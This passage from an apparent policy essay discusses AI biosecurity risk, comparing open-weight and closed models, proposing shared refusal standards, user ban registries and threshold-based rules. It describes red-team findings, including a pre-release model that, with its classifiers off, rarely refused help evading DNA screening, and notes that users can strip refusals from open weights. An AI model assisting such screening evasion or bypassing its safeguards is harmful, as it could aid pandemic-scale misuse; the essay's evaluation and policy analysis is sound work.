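For biology, the evidence is less direct. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 (90.9%) and below GPT-5.5 (95.5%). On a second, harder set, it scored 74.5%, compared with 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 79.0% for GPT-5.5. These questions also cover physics and chemistry, and none involves hands-on laboratory work. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models did, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

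*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model in August 2025 on a test of practical biological know-how. AISI has since found that leading models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. If a malicious user needs only expert-level advice, a model several months behind the best may already be good enough.

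So a lone restriction is easier to justify for new cyber capabilities than for biological knowledge that open models already have. Defenders can repair software within months, but a new vaccine or a wider system for screening DNA orders may take years. The size of H is one reason to restrict biological knowledge anyway. Even if 95% of would-be attackers could do as well with another model, stopping the other 5% might be worth a lot of inconvenience when one success could start a pandemic.

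Judging each model only by what it adds can also miss risk that builds up over several releases. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes how OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and compared the result with existing models. In June 2026 Anthropic similarly defended Fable 5 by noting that weaker public models could find the same flaws. The comparison is fair for any one release, but each new model raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

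### What a shared minimum would contain

If every capable model refused the same narrow set of requests, a misuser would gain nothing by switching between them. Marshall and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on a definition of dangerous biological content. Under their proposal, developers would grant access according to BioTIER's three sets of topics and remove the highest-risk material from training data. They would also test and report their safeguards the same way so that outsiders could compare them.

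However, a minimum standard based on refusals would do little for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals. For these models, the standard would have to cover what developers leave in the weights and when they publish the weights. It could require developers to filter training data and test the model with its refusals removed.

Z.ai offers a modest precedent for controlling when a model's weights are released. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. A short hold gives defenders some warning, but later findings on GLM-5.3's safeguards suggest that the hold didn't fix the underlying problem.

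Illinois keeps a registry of patients who carry highly resistant bacteria, and any registered facility can check it before admitting someone. AI providers could similarly share a list of users banned for serious misuse, which would make it harder for those users to move from one closed provider to the next. But a virologist whom one company wrongly banned would lose access at every provider that used the list, so it would need strict evidence for each entry and a way to appeal.

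A shared minimum can also spread blind spots like the one BioTIER found on a single high-risk theme, because developers who all train to the same test might miss the same dangers. Marshall and colleagues recommend using varied adversarial tests and revising the categories regularly.

### Who could set it

Common refusal tests are the furthest along, though they remain voluntary. SecureBio now publishes regular BioTIER results for models from ten developers and tests some models before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its outer classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so OpenAI repaired a second layer of protection.

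Industry bodies could make such a test a condition of membership. The Frontier Model Forum's list of biological safeguards already gives developers a common vocabulary. But the condition would bind only members, so a misuser could still turn to any capable model from outside the group.

Governments can reach more companies, but existing arrangements leave gaps. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported in August that the White House's voluntary framework reviewed certain closed models for cyber risk but so far did not cover open ones. It therefore missed the models that misusers are most likely to switch to. The EU's AI Act has placed obligations on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Marshall and colleagues want rules on biosecurity testing to refer to a standard benchmark, since a developer could otherwise pick an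 easy one.

Neither US nor EU law can recall weights that a company has published elsewhere. CAISI can at least test such models without the developer's help, as it did when it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which significantly hinders many casual misusers but not someone who already has a copy.

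The main objection to shared rules is that they could entrench the largest firms. OpenAI spent 700,000 GPU hours searching for jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, and few start-ups could match that. Large firms would also have the most influence over an industry standard, and might base it on what they already do. A rule that kept capable models closed would remove these firms' cheapest competitors. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Open models also let hospitals and laboratories keep their data on their own machines.

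This objection is strong against a licence for all AI development or a general ban on open weights, but weaker against minimum requirements that cover a narrow set of topics and apply only above a capability threshold. Most small developers would never reach that threshold. Public institutes could run the tests at no charge, which would remove part of larger developers' cost advantage. A start-up that crossed the threshold would still have to pay for data filtering and might have to delay its release. Those requirements are reasonable for a company of any size if its model could help someone start an epidemic.
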